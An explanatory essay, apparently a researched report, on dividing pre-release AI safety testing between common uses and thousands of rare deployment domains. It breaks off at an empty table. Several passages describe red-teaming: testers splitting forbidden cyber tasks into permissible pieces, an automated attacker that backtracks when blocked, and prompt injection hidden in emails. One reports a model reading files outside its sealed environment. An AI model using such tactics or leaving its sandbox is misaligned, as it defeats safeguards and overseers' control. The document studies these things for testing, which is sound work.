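# Dividing AI safety testing among many rarely used applications: one shared budget or a guaranteed minimum for each

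## What is being divided, and why rare uses make it hard

A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, serves people in thousands of settings. The same model debugs software, summarises meetings, works out drug doses for a veterinary practice and drafts letters for tenants in Hindi. Before a release, the developer tests the model for safety with a fixed number of test conversations, a few experts and a deadline. Those tests cover only a small part of what users will do, and most settings are individually rare. So the developer has to decide how much testing each setting gets. It can use most of one shared budget where it expects the most harm, set aside a minimum for every setting on its list, or combine the two.

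AI researchers have written little about this choice as a distinct problem. Survey statisticians, software testers, game theorists and decision theorists have studied similar problems for much longer, and many of the usable results are theirs. Whether each result applies to language models has to be judged case by case.

### Safety evaluations and red-teaming

A safety evaluation tests how likely a model is to cause harm or to help someone else cause it. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a guide from the company that makes the Claude models, distinguishes such tests from capability tests, which measure what a model can do. In a safety evaluation, the tester gives the model an input and judges whether its response was right. The input may be a request for something harmful, such as instructions for self-harm, or an innocent request where a bad answer could hurt someone,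 such as Anthropic's example of a question about the right dose of a drug.

Developers use test results to decide whether a model is ready for release, which safeguards to release with it, and what the next round of safety training should target. They also base public claims on these results. When Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means, by its own account, that the model scored better "on a set of evals someone built", so the claim doesn't cover uses left out of that set.

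Developers publish much of this in a system card, a document that accompanies a model and reports its safety tests (some companies call it a "model card"). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, runs to more than 200 pages and shows how the common kinds of test work. In the simplest kind, the tester sends one prompt and grades one answer. Anthropic did this with harmful prompts, and again with harmless prompts on the same sensitive subjects, to see whether the model refused requests it should answer.

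Longer tests need more preparation. An expert on the company's policies first specifies an imaginary user's persona, goal and tactics. A second AI model then plays that user in a multi-turn conversation with the model being tested, and Anthropic grades the whole exchange against a rubric for that kind of risk. To test for covert influence campaigns, Anthropic prepared 16 scenarios and generated ten conversations from each, 160 in all.

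Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a model misbehave. *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, traces the name to military war games in which American "blue teams" faced "red teams" playing the enemy. Cybersecurity firms borrowed the term for staged break-ins. With a language model, testers may start from a description of what the model must not do, then try different ways to make it do those things. A successful attempt proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one doesn't rule weaknesses out, because another tester might have thought of an approach that worked.

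Red-teaming also depends on how a company predicts its model will affect the world when it plans an exercise, as CSET points out. The company picks testers and scenarios to match that prediction, so if nobody there thinks of veterinary practices, no vet joins the red team.

### What the tests use up

The evaluation budget consists of the test conversations, expert hours, computing and staff attention available for safety testing one release. Some of these are far scarcer than others.

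Computing is the cheap part of testing. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists the price of its newest top model as $8 per million tokens (word fragments) read and $40 per million written. If a five-turn test conversation involves reading 25,000 tokens and writing 5,000, counting the simulated user and an AI grader, it costs 40 cents, and 200,000 such conversations cost $80,000. A large AI company can afford that, even if the model reasons at length before each answer, which could raise the bill several times over. A developer running its own model also pays less than the list price.

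At one minute per conversation, a person would need more than 3,300 hours, close to two years of full-time work, to read 200,000 conversations, which is why testers use AI graders. CSET's *AI Red-Teaming Design*, a survey of 23 red-teaming resources, found AI graders in over half of the testing tools and found no tool with explicit provision for human scoring. AI graders are much faster than people, but they can be biased or miss another model's mistake, and the survey found nothing in the tools' documentation on how reliable the scores are. This is more worrying in unusual fields. For example, a grader that lacks the safe dose for a ferret will pass wrong answers as readily as right ones, and the errors will go uncaught until someone who knows the dose checks them.

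Expert hours are even scarcer, and developers have concentrated them on a few subjects. *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety*, an early account of such work from Anthropic, reports that leading biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours on one model over six months. The exercises have since grown. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the system card for Anthropic's newest model on two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths. Each scenario had 16 participants, who could spend up to 16 hours each. If everyone used the full time, the two scenarios took 512 hours of skilled work.

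Findings also take up staff attention, because someone has to assess them. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, spent roughly 74 hours attacking the cybersecurity safeguards of Claude Fable 5.1, sent over 6,500 requests and reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic then reviewed the transcripts. In one case the model had found and patched a flaw, which the company's policy allows. In the other ten, the testers had split a forbidden task into permissible pieces. Only four of those ten sessions led to a working exploit, each time with help from a second, weaker model.

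Automation is changing some of these costs. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that an automated red-teaming system had met a goal set in February, which was to find at least as much as all the participants in its bug bounty together could. (A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses.) The goal covered ways past the filters that guard against chemical and biological weapons, a subject on which the company had already spent years and much expert time. A new subject lacks that groundwork, so someone who knows the field must first define what a dangerous answer looks like there. For a developer testing rare uses, the main expense is therefore opening each new domain, since further conversations in it cost only cents each.

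There is also no good way to convert an hour of red-teaming into an equivalent number of automated conversations. Red-teaming depends so much on context and judgment that teams report it inconsistently, as Ji and Shea-Blymyer observe in *Improving AI Red-Teaming by Systematizing Red-Teaming Reports*.

### Deployment domains and harm areas

A deployment domain is a setting in which people use a model, such as veterinary dosing advice. A harm area is a kind of damage that a developer tests for, such as self-harm. One harm area can appear in many domains. For example, a person at risk of suicide might pose as a pet owner and ask a veterinary assistant which dose would be fatal. The same assistant can also cause damage unrelated to self-harm, such as killing a dog by misplacing a decimal point in its dose.

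Developers divide their testing mainly by harm area. The harmful prompts used to test Claude Fable 5.1 covered 16 policy areas in seven languages. Public test sets are also organized by harm area. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) combined five existing sets of test questions and sorted the risks into violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. A company may consider both harm area and industry when it writes its rules for users. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* mentions critical areas such as child safety and election integrity and, separately, guidance for particular industries.

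Testing by harm area is practical because the list is short, a company can hire a specialist for each area, and a request for help with fraud looks much the same wherever it comes from. But the score for a harm area combines results from whatever settings the test writers had in mind. Anthropic's tests covered seven languages, including Hindi. A good score in Hindi is some evidence that the model refuses harmful requests in that language, but little evidence that it gives a tenant in Lucknow the right notice period.

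Red-teamers come closer to testing by domain when they write a threat model, which describes the system, its possible weaknesses and the circumstances in which those would matter. One example in CSET's survey is a general chatbot with some legal knowledge. Users without legal training act on its false advice, and a court fines them for relying on it. This threat model covers both the harm and the setting, but writing one takes thought, and a designer writes it for a single exercise, while there are thousands of settings.

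### Sharing the budget or setting some of it aside

With a shared budget, the developer can spend money and time on any domain, without reserving any for a particular one. With a partitioned budget, the developer divides everything among the domains in advance. A guaranteed minimum is an amount of testing that every listed domain receives, whatever its estimated risk. The minimums need not use up the whole budget, and the developer can treat the remainder as shared, so many workable plans combine guaranteed minimums with a shared budget.

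The case for a shared budget is that the money goes where the risk is greatest. A hundred test conversations do more good in an application where a failure is likely and would hurt many people than in one where it is unlikely and would hurt few. Fixing shares in advance commits testing to applications where little is at stake.

The argument for a guaranteed minimum is that every domain gets some testing. Risk estimates are least reliable where no one has tested, so a developer who allocates tests strictly by estimated risk can skip the same domain release after release based on a guess. People who use the model in that domain rely on the developer's assurance of safety as much as other users do.

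### A developer with 200,000 test conversations

Suppose a developer can run 200,000 test conversations for one release. Common uses, such as programming and everyday writing, make up 80% of the model's traffic. The other 20% is spread evenly over 2,000 rare domains, such as veterinary dosing advice and tenancy letters in Hindi. Each rare domain therefore has an exposure (its share of all conversations) of 0.01%, or one conversation in ten thousand.

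The developer could draw its test conversations at random from traffic. Each rare domain would then get about 20, though chance would leave some with a dozen and others with close to 30. Or the developer could guarantee every rare domain 50 conversations. That would take 2,000 × 50 = 100,000 conversations, or half the budget, for domains that make up a fifth of the traffic.

| | Random sample of traffic | Minimum of 50 per rare domain |
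|---|---|---|
| Each rare domain | about 20 | at least 50 |
| All 2,000 rare domains | about 40,000 | at least 100,000 |
| Common uses | about 160,000 | at most 100,000 |

Guaranteeing each rare domain 100 conversations would use up the whole budget and leave nothing for the uses that make up most of the traffic.

In real usage, some rare domains are many times larger than others, and a developer has to find out which domains exist before it can guarantee each one a minimum. The example counts only conversations because they are easy to count, but expert time would run out much sooner. If a developer spread the 512 hours that went into the two scenarios on viruses and rare earths evenly over 2,000 rare domains, each domain would get about 15 minutes.

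## Where published system cards show testing going

Developers don't publish their testing budgets, but their system cards often state how many prompts, conversations or experts a test used. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is detailed enough to use as an example. Fable is the version for general use and has extra safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, which are relaxed in Mythos for vetted customers.

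Anthropic published a card for version 5.2 in November 2026. Mowshowitz's section-by-section commentary on it covers the same main chapters in the same order, so the layout has stayed the same through at least one release.

### How Anthropic's card divides its pages

Anthropic devotes 192 pages to results, in seven chapters.

| Chapter | Pages | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling policy | 31 | Chemical and biological weapons; dangers from models that act autonomously |
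| Cyber | 14 | Finding and exploiting software flaws; ways around the safeguards |
| Harmful requests | 18 | 16 policy areas, with separate sections on child safety, mental health, political bias and elections |
| Agents | 13 | Malicious tasks; instructions that attackers hide in web pages or emails |
| Alignment | 49 | Deception, evasion of oversight and other unwanted conduct by the model |
| Model welfare | 27 | The model's own apparent wellbeing |
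| Capabilities | 40 | Coding, science, office work, law, health, languages |

Ninety-four pages, about half the total, cover cyber, alignment and the scaling policy, which is Anthropic's set of rules for catastrophic risks. The harms that most users could plausibly encounter, such as bad advice in a mental health crisis, appear mainly in the 18 pages on harmful requests.

### Every harm area gets something

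Those 18 pages describe something close to a guaranteed minimum, though Anthropic doesn't call it that. Anthropic tests both harmful and harmless single prompts in the same 16 policy areas and seven languages. If every area appears in every language, there are 112 combinations, and each gets some testing whether or not anyone expects problems there.

Anthropic publishes the overall rate without the number of prompts, so a reader can't tell how big the minimum is. A minimum of 50 prompts for each of 112 combinations would require only 5,600 prompts, compared with the 100,000 conversations needed to give 2,000 rare domains the same guarantee in the earlier example.

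The areas also stay on the list from one release to the next. Three weeks after Fable 5.1, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 with a card that covers the same areas. Anthropic found that the new model handled long conversations about biological weapons better than its predecessor, Opus 5, but handled those about surveillance and influence operations worse. A developer that tested only where the last model had failed might have missed changes like these.

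The list sometimes changes. According to *Section 8*, a summary of the appendix to the card for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, Anthropic added a category for illegal and controlled substances. It also separated suicide and self-harm from disordered eating and merged two child-safety categories. These changes matter when each category has its own allotment, because a subject with its own category is no longer hidden in a broader average.

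Long conversations take more preparation than single prompts, and tests that use them have small samples. The new influence-operations test has the 160 conversations described earlier. Simulated users ask for networks of invented citizens, a government's propaganda adapted to new audiences, or profiles of dissidents. Much of the work looks routine, such as debugging code or editing copy, and the user reveals the deception gradually. Anthropic counts partial help as a failure.

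For suicide and self-harm, Anthropic judged the bare model's behaviour appropriate throughout in 60% of conversations, with a margin of 14 percentage points either way. It doesn't state how many conversations it ran, but the margin allows an estimate. For a proportion p from n independent conversations, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

With p = 0.60 and a margin of 0.14, n is about 47. The same formula gives about 140 conversations for child safety, where the result was 84%, plus or minus 6 points. Anthropic may have calculated its margins in some other way, but the formula is consistent with the margins for the older Opus 5. Anthropic pooled runs with and without extended reasoning for that model, which should double the sample, and the formula gives about twice as many conversations in both areas.

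Some areas get less than that. Disordered eating, for example, has no multi-turn score, only a description by Anthropic's policy experts of what they saw in the conversations.

Anthropic warns against comparing these scores across areas, because each area has its own grading rubric. A 60% in self-harm and an 84% in child safety therefore don't establish that the model is more dangerous in self-harm. A developer that used the ranking to divide money for the next round of testing would partly be responding to how strict each rubric was.

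### Attackers and weapons get far more

The outside tests of Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards were much larger. Anthropic reports that one firm, 10a Labs, ran more than 6,700 automated and manual prompts and couldn't produce anything an attacker could use as a weapon. Those prompts were in addition to the 6,500 requests from Trajectory Labs. Gray Swan, another firm, used an automated attacker on 24 files with known flaws and on 200 questions, half of them harmful and half "dual-use", meaning useful to both attackers and defenders. It got useful information on two of the 200 questions, both dual-use.

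Anthropic also has its own automated attacker. It can call the model up to 400 times in a session, detect when the safeguards have blocked it, and return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. Each task ends with an automatic check of whether the attack worked, for example whether the files in a test directory were actually encrypted.

Putting 6,700 prompts next to 47 conversations exaggerates the difference. An attacker can use up hundreds of prompts on one task, and a conversation has several turns. The two kinds of test also have different aims: the cyber testers are looking for any way through, while the self-harm test estimates how often the model goes wrong with certain kinds of users. But suppose that twenty prompts count as one conversation. The two firms' 13,200 prompts would then equal 660 conversations, or fourteen times the self-harm sample. (This leaves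 out the single prompts about self-harm, and also everything Anthropic's own attacker did.)

Testing in biology and chemistry relies on experts' time. For one exercise on Fable 5.1, Anthropic paired five PhD-level biologists with specialists in language models and gave them 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Other experts worked through catastrophic scenarios with a version of the model that had no safety training, then rated how much it had helped. Even after all this work, the ratings varied widely. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it zero out of four.

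The exercises for version 5.2 raise a similar problem. In the scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of the 16 participants thought they couldn't have finished in time without the model, as did 14 of the 16 in the rare-earths scenario. Mowshowitz, who quotes these figures, agrees with Anthropic that the model had not reached the next danger threshold for biology, but wants to know what score would have reached it. Without knowing that score, an outsider can't judge how much more testing would have been worth paying for.

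Anthropic explains when it leaves out such work. For a model that doesn't push the frontier, it may skip uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people carry out a dangerous task, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment. This is shared-budget reasoning, in which expert time goes to tests that could change a decision and no area is guaranteed a share. Within a single release, Anthropic therefore combines a fixed list for ordinary harm areas with discretionary spending on catastrophic ones.

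### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI also focuses mainly on catastrophic risks. In its July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, it treats all three models as highly capable in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, but not in AI self-improvement, and it adapts the safeguards to each model.

According to an August update, OpenAI runs its more ordinary safety tests, including those on disallowed content and mental health, at the lowest reasoning setting in which it deploys a model, because that setting covers "the vast majority of usage". It measures capabilities at the highest setting. Testing safety at the lowest setting makes the figures more representative of most conversations, but people who select longer reasoning or have unusual uses have to assume that the results carry over.

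The August update also contains OpenAI's first dedicated tests for users under 18. These tests group cases by user age, so they span multiple harm areas and deployment domains. For example, a teenager may bring up self-harm while asking for help with homework.

The largest sample in any of these documents comes from programming. For GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026, OpenAI ran a simulation with more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, its coding tool. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as the earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. That one test would use more than a quarter of the 200,000 conversations in the earlier example, all on a very common application. This is presumably partly because an AI company produces coding tasks every working day and has no such supply of questions from vets. OpenAI also discusses in the system card how a model's awareness of being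 tested limits what its alignment results can show about its behaviour elsewhere, a problem that more tasks of the same kind won't solve.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) summarizes essential information, including limitations and safety performance. The company publishes the full results of its frontier evaluations in separate safety reports. These documents are for the Gemini 3 series, and the company's practice may have changed since.

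In its safety report for Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind describes how it chose which chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios to focus on. It estimated the harm in each from published research, case studies, expert surveys and its own experts' judgment. It calls the estimates "highly uncertain" because there is little historical data, but still uses them to set priorities. Of the practices described here, this comes closest to openly dividing effort by estimated risk. However, it compares weapons risks only with one another, so it doesn't show how much effort they should get relative to, say, wrong medical advice.

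| | Anthropic, Fable 5.1 | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra | Google, Gemini 3 series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks covered | Chemical, biological, autonomy, cyber | Cyber, biological and chemical, AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear |
| Other tests | 16 policy areas in seven languages | Disallowed content, mental health, users under 18 | Safety performance, summarised in the card |
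| A published sample size | About 4,100 sessions in a behavioural audit | More than 54,000 coding tasks | – |
| How effort is directed | Fixed list of harm areas; costly trials mainly for frontier models | Safety tests at the most used reasoning setting | Weapons scenarios ranked by estimated harm |

These three companies may not be typical. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel et al., 2025) studied 186 reports that developers published with their models, along with evaluations that appeared after release. It found that developers reported little about social impacts, and less about bias and environmental impact over time. Academics, nonprofits and other outsiders covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously.

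Reuel and colleagues also interviewed developers about information only they can supply, such as where their training data came from. Developers often gave such disclosures low priority unless they helped a product win users or satisfied a regulator. If the same is true of safety tests, rare uses are likely to get little testing, because each has few customers and regulators seldom ask about it.

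### Reading a budget from a card

None of this measures spending directly, and page counts are especially unreliable. Model welfare gets 27 pages and harmful requests get 18, but that doesn't show that Anthropic spends 50% more on welfare. Charts and definitions take up much of the alignment chapter, and AI systems did most of the work it describes. They generated tens of thousands of transcripts, though Anthropic adds that the review took "many person-days of expert time". The biology and chemistry tests take up only about 16 pages but needed several panels of specialists.

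Developers also run tests that they don't publish. METR (2026), an independent evaluator that assessed Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research, received scores from Anthropic on 212 benchmarks. The capabilities chapter of the card names fewer than 40. METR had ten business days of access and ran only a few tests itself, so it based its conclusions mainly on what Anthropic supplied. METR (2026) also assessed version 5.2's ability to do AI research, again before release and without payment. Outside scrutiny has thus also gone largely to catastrophic risks.

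Much of the work on catastrophic risks appears outside system cards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, devotes more than 60 pages to one danger, a misaligned model in a high-stakes setting. Google's full safety reports are also separate from its cards. Anyone who counts only a card's pages will therefore underestimate the effort that goes into these risks.

Cards for smaller releases rely on earlier ones. OpenAI's August update, for example, refers readers to the GPT-5.6 card for the safeguards, which are the same. A card with little detail may therefore follow a lot of testing on a similar model or very little, and readers can't always tell which. Fortune reported that OpenAI published no technical safety report for GPT-4.1 in 2025, on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model". People can ask such a model about veterinary doses, just as they can ask a frontier model.

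Spending also continues after release. OpenAI monitors every external use of Astra where the model operates tools, and describes the computing cost as significant. Because the monitoring covers all such use, it includes rare domains automatically. But it looks for misaligned behaviour, such as a model acting against its instructions. A wrong dose given by mistake is a different kind of failure, and a monitor can miss it just as an AI grader can.

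System cards are better evidence of what developers prioritise in testing than of how much testing they do. The unpublished work that has come to light mostly concerns catastrophic risks and general capabilities, so it gives no reason to think that developers secretly favour rare everyday uses. A company also has few reasons to hide a test of dosing advice, whereas it has good reasons to keep details of a weapons test private. If a card of more than 200 pages mentions no test of dosing advice, probably nobody ran a substantial one, though this inference is weaker for a short card.

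### Nothing yet guarantees a minimum by deployment domain

A few tests are divided by the setting in which people use the model. The clearest examples concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email. Anthropic reports results from a Gray Swan benchmark with 37 scenarios, in which the model writes code, uses software tools or operates a computer through its screen. With 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 1.0% of cases overall, with rates of 4.1% for computer use, 0.3% for coding and zero for other tools. A company planning to let the model operate its staff's computers would learn more from the 4.1% than from the overall rate.

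Anthropic also tests these settings in other ways, with 40 scenarios for coding, 14 for computer use and 110 for web browsers. The attacker gets 200 attempts at each coding and computer-use scenario, and ten at each browser scenario. These are substantial samples, but each setting is a way of operating a computer and can cover many applications. A browser agent, for example, might book a flight or order medicine for a horse.

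Anthropic's capabilities chapter covers some occupations, with five pages on professional tasks, including legal work, and less than two on healthcare. Those benchmarks mainly measure how useful the model is, though a poor medical answer can also be dangerous. Health is the domain closest to having its own allotment of testing, but it is a large, well-studied field with ready-made benchmarks, and a good result there wouldn't show that the model knows which human painkillers are poisonous to cats.

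Anthropic's broadest test is its automated behavioural audit. People wrote most of its roughly 2,100 scenario descriptions. An AI investigator plays out the scenarios with the model in about 4,100 sessions, and another AI scores the model's conduct on several dozen traits. Anthropic scores every transcript on every relevant trait, so a conversation about personal finance also gets a score for political propaganda. This is an efficient way to catch behaviour where no one expected it.

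This doesn't guarantee a minimum for each domain, however. The scenarios were chosen because they might reveal misconduct, and Anthropic points out that they don't reflect the distribution of real use. Most are in English. Even if every scenario came from a different domain, each domain would get only about two sessions. Anthropic regards the scores as useful mainly for comparing models, since their absolute level depends on the mix of scenarios. A tenants' advice service couldn't use them to estimate how often the model will mislead its clients.

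The audit also misses some problems. An outside partner discovered, outside Anthropic's own evaluations, that Fable 5.1 had read files beyond the sealed environment it was supposed to work in. Anthropic lists very long tasks and groups of cooperating agents among the situations its audit covers thinly.

Google reviews applications as well as models before launch, and after release it studies usage logs to identify new patterns of adoption. Every new application therefore gets some attention, which is a kind of minimum. But a general chatbot counts as one application however many professions use it. Google could learn from the logs that vets have started to rely on the chatbot, but someone would still have to decide to test the doses it gives them.

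Test results can depend heavily on the setting. In the self-harm test, the bare model behaved appropriately in 60% of conversations, compared with 94%, plus or minus 7 points, on claude.ai, Anthropic's own consumer service. The service adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message. Anthropic had revised this prompt before launch to correct weaknesses its experts had found. Other companies build on the bare model and write their own instructions. Anthropic encourages them to add comparable safeguards, but neither figure measures how the model behaves in a counselling app or a pet-health app with a different prompt.

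The system cards show minimums for harm areas and much deeper work on a few catastrophic risks, but no guaranteed minimum for deployment domains. Anthropic has already used a technique that could help create one. To find out how often its cyber safeguards obstruct legitimate work, it sampled cyber-related traffic from two older models and had an AI grader pick out the purely defensive sessions. It could sample conversations about animal medicine or tenancy law in a similar way if someone first put those subjects on a list.

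## Listing the domains and estimating what is at stake in each

A developer could build its list of domains from occupations, topics found by clustering real conversations, harm areas, or products and languages. These lists differ enormously in length, and each leaves out some uses.

### Where a list can come from

The Anthropic Economic Index, a continuing study of how people use Claude, sorts conversations by occupation. An AI model matches each conversation to a task in O*NET, a US government database that describes what people do in each job. The first paper, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), covered over four million conversations. By January 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported more than 3,000 different work tasks on its consumer service.

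An occupational list stays stable between releases, includes work that nobody has yet brought to the model, and lets the developer identify which professional could grade the answers. But it describes American jobs, and people also use chatbots outside work. In its March report, Anthropic (2026) classed 42% of conversations on the consumer service as personal. Matching conversations to occupational tasks may also put a pet owner's question about a dose under a vet's tasks, although the owner is much less likely than a vet to notice a mistake.

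Clustering derives the list of domains from the conversations themselves. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's tool of the same name, now called Anthropic Insights. An AI model first summarises the topic of each conversation without private details. The tool then converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together, and an algorithm called k-means divides the embeddings into groups. The model names the groups and arranges them in a hierarchy, from a few dozen broad subjects down to thousands of narrow ones. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio reconstructed the categories with 94% accuracy. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81.

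This method can find uses nobody thought of, but it is weakest on rare ones. K-means groups unusual topics poorly, and to protect privacy, Clio discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) adds that some published clusters combine unrelated activities that were too small to publish separately. Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially.

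Anthropic switches off the minimums for safety investigations, so its safety staff could see a small cluster of questions about ferrets that the company would never publish. The analysis in the Clio paper also leaves out business customers, which is a serious gap if most vets use the model through software their practice buys.

A list of harm areas is short, but it doesn't show who uses the model or for what. Products and languages are easy to count because most conversations belong to one product and one main language. But these categories are very broad. A Hindi chatbot, for example, may handle both homework and rent disputes.

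Looking at one country or language at a time can reveal uses that a global list hides. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 paid participants in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They first sorted the conversations into OpenAI's 24 standard topics, where a question about symptoms and one about religious practice can both count as "Practical Guidance". They then clustered each country's conversations separately, and the clusters included health and wellness in India and Brazil, translation between Urdu and English in Pakistan, and religious questions in Nigeria and Pakistan. The participants all did small paid jobs online, so the study is better evidence that these uses exist than of how common they are nationally.

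A developer can combine the methods by clustering conversations within each product and major language to find candidate domains, then going through the occupational list to see which professions are missing. Harm areas are most useful afterwards, as a checklist of what to test in each domain.

### How thinly people spread their use

How concentrated AI use looks depends on how broad the categories are. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 study of OpenAI's data by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, found that three broad topics made up nearly 80% of conversations. A summary by United Nations University puts practical guidance at about 29% and information-seeking at 24%, with tutoring alone at about 10% of messages. Anthropic sorts use into much narrower occupational tasks. The ten most common tasks accounted for 19% of conversations on its consumer service in February 2026, down from 24%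 three months earlier.

The latest edition of the Economic Index, from June 2026, adds a classification of the model's outputs. Anthropic (2026) sorted them into more than 30 types, and explanations were the most common.

| Data | Categories | Share of the largest |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Chatterji and colleagues | Broad topics | Top three: nearly 80% |
| Claude consumer service, 2024, Tamkin and colleagues | Clusters, at the top level | Web and mobile development: over 10% |
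| Claude consumer service, February 2026, Anthropic | Occupational tasks | Top ten: 19% |
| Claude through other companies' software, February 2026, Anthropic | Occupational tasks | Top ten: 33% |
| Claude conversations, June 2026 report, Anthropic | Types of output | Explanations: 17% |

A developer needs figures from its own traffic because usage also differs between companies. Chatterji and colleagues found that programming was a relatively small part of ChatGPT use. On Claude's consumer service, computing and mathematical tasks made up 35% of conversations in February.

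In the January figures, the top ten tasks made up 24% of conversations, which leaves 76% for about 3,000 others, an average of roughly 0.025% each, or one conversation in 4,000. A random sample of 200,000 test conversations would include about 50 for an average task among these 3,000. Most would probably get fewer, because a handful of large tasks raise the average. Many of the 3,000 are kinds of programming or writing, so not all of them are rare domains like the one in the earlier example.

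Published data is a poor guide to the rarest uses. Anthropic's *Data Documentation* for the January report sets a minimum of 200 conversations for a country and 100 for a region within one, but gives no figure for tasks. In a sample of a million conversations, a domain with an exposure of 0.01% would appear about 100 times, so it would be left out of the results if Anthropic applied the 200-conversation country minimum to topics. In the samples of about 250,000 conversations that Anthropic analysed for outside researchers in 2026, it would appear about 25 times.

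### The list can decide the result

If a developer guarantees every domain 50 test conversations, using OpenAI's 24 topics as the list requires 1,200 conversations. Using 3,000 occupational tasks requires 150,000, or three-quarters of the 200,000 in the earlier example, even though the users and their risks are the same.

The same thing happens on a smaller scale when the developer splits a domain. Dividing veterinary dosing into ten domains by type of animal raises its guaranteed conversations from 50 to 500, while merging ten existing animal domains into one cuts their total from 500 to 50. A random sample of traffic avoids this problem because veterinary dosing gets about 20 conversations however it is divided.

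Fixing the total budget doesn't remove the incentive to split domains. Suppose the developer sets aside 100,000 test conversations and divides them equally among 2,000 domains. Splitting one domain into ten raises its share from 1/2,000 to 10/2,009, almost tenfold, and takes less than one conversation from each other domain. Other teams have little reason to object to a single split, so every team in the company has an incentive to ask for one. How the developer divides the domains can also make published results misleading.

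Raw clusters are an unstable basis for the list of domains, because two runs on the same conversations produce different clusters. Veterinary dosing might get one guaranteed minimum after the first run and three after the second. Anthropic recommends using fixed categories to measure how common something is, and using clusters only to see what each category contains. A developer that assigns minimums should settle its list of domains before it sees the test results, and record its reasons if it later splits a domain.

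Splitting a domain in two is defensible if the parts can fail for different reasons. A model might know the usual doses for dogs but not that cats can't safely take some common human painkillers, so it makes sense to test cats and dogs separately, but mostly not spaniels and terriers. A split is also reasonable if failures would harm different people. A vet may notice that a dose is ten times too high, while a pet owner may simply give it. The parts may also need different experts. Rent law varies between Indian states, so a lawyer who can grade letters for Lucknow may not be the right one for Mumbai. If the same test conversations and the same grader would do for both parts, the developer should merge them.

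Some conversations belong to more than one domain. Anthropic estimates that roughly 10% of conversations on its consumer service cover several topics, though its clustering tool assigns each to only one. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella warn against treating emotional support and practical tasks as separate domains, because users in the four countries they studied often mix them. Counting such a conversation towards both domains is better than creating a new one for every combination.

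### Estimating traffic in domains not yet seen

Any list based on a sample will miss some domains. The Good-Turing rule, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, estimates how much traffic the missed domains contain. Ecologists use it to estimate the chance that the next animal they catch will belong to a species they haven't caught before. The rule also works for AI conversations if the developer samples them at random.

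The developer sorts *n* conversations into domains and counts the domains that appear exactly once. If there are *N*₁ of these, then

share of traffic in unseen domains ≈ *N*₁ / *n*.

For example, if 400 domains appear once in 10,000 conversations, about 400/10,000 = 4% of traffic lies in domains that the sample missed.

To see why this works, suppose we remove one conversation from the sample at random. Its domain is absent from the remaining conversations only if it appeared exactly once in the full sample, which happens with probability *N*₁/*n*. The removed conversation is a random draw from traffic, so the next conversation has roughly the same chance of coming from a new domain.

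We can check the rule on the earlier example, which has 2,000 rare domains with 0.01% of traffic each. A sample of 10,000 conversations misses any given one of them with probability (1 − 0.0001)^10,000, or about 37%. It therefore misses about 736 domains, which hold 7.4% of traffic. About 736 domains also appear in the sample exactly once, so the rule also gives 7.4%.

With 100,000 conversations, the chance of missing a domain of this size falls below one in 20,000. Processing that many would cost about $50 at the price of the Clio run, far less than testing the domains afterwards.

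The developer can't use the rule to estimate how many domains are missing or how dangerous they are. If unseen domains make up 4% of traffic, there could be 400 of them with 0.01% each, or 40,000 with 0.0001% each.

The estimate also depends on careful labelling. Published data won't work, because privacy minimums remove the domains that appear only once. K-means won't work either, because it puts every conversation into some group, so a single question about a llama may be grouped with questions about dogs. The developer needs internal data and a labeller that can answer "none of these". Inconsistent names make the estimate too high. If half of the 400 single-conversation domains are already on the list under other names, the estimate falls to 2%. Someone should therefore read through the labels, which takes an hour or two.

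A fixed list can look more complete than it is. Almost all the occupational tasks that Anthropic saw in February had appeared in earlier samples, but this is weak evidence about uses that O*NET doesn't describe. New features can also create domains that no past sample contains. In October 2024, Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer, and ran Clio on conversations that used this feature to look for uses and harms it hadn't foreseen.

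### Exposure, failure rate and severity

Once the developer has a list, it can estimate what is at stake in each domain with a standard formula from risk analysis:

expected harm = exposure × failure rate × severity.

Severity here means the average damage from one failure. Multiplying the result by the total number of conversations gives the total expected harm. The table uses invented figures for 100 million conversations, and one point of severity equals an hour of wasted work.

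| Domain | Exposure | Conversations | Failure rate | Failures | Severity | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
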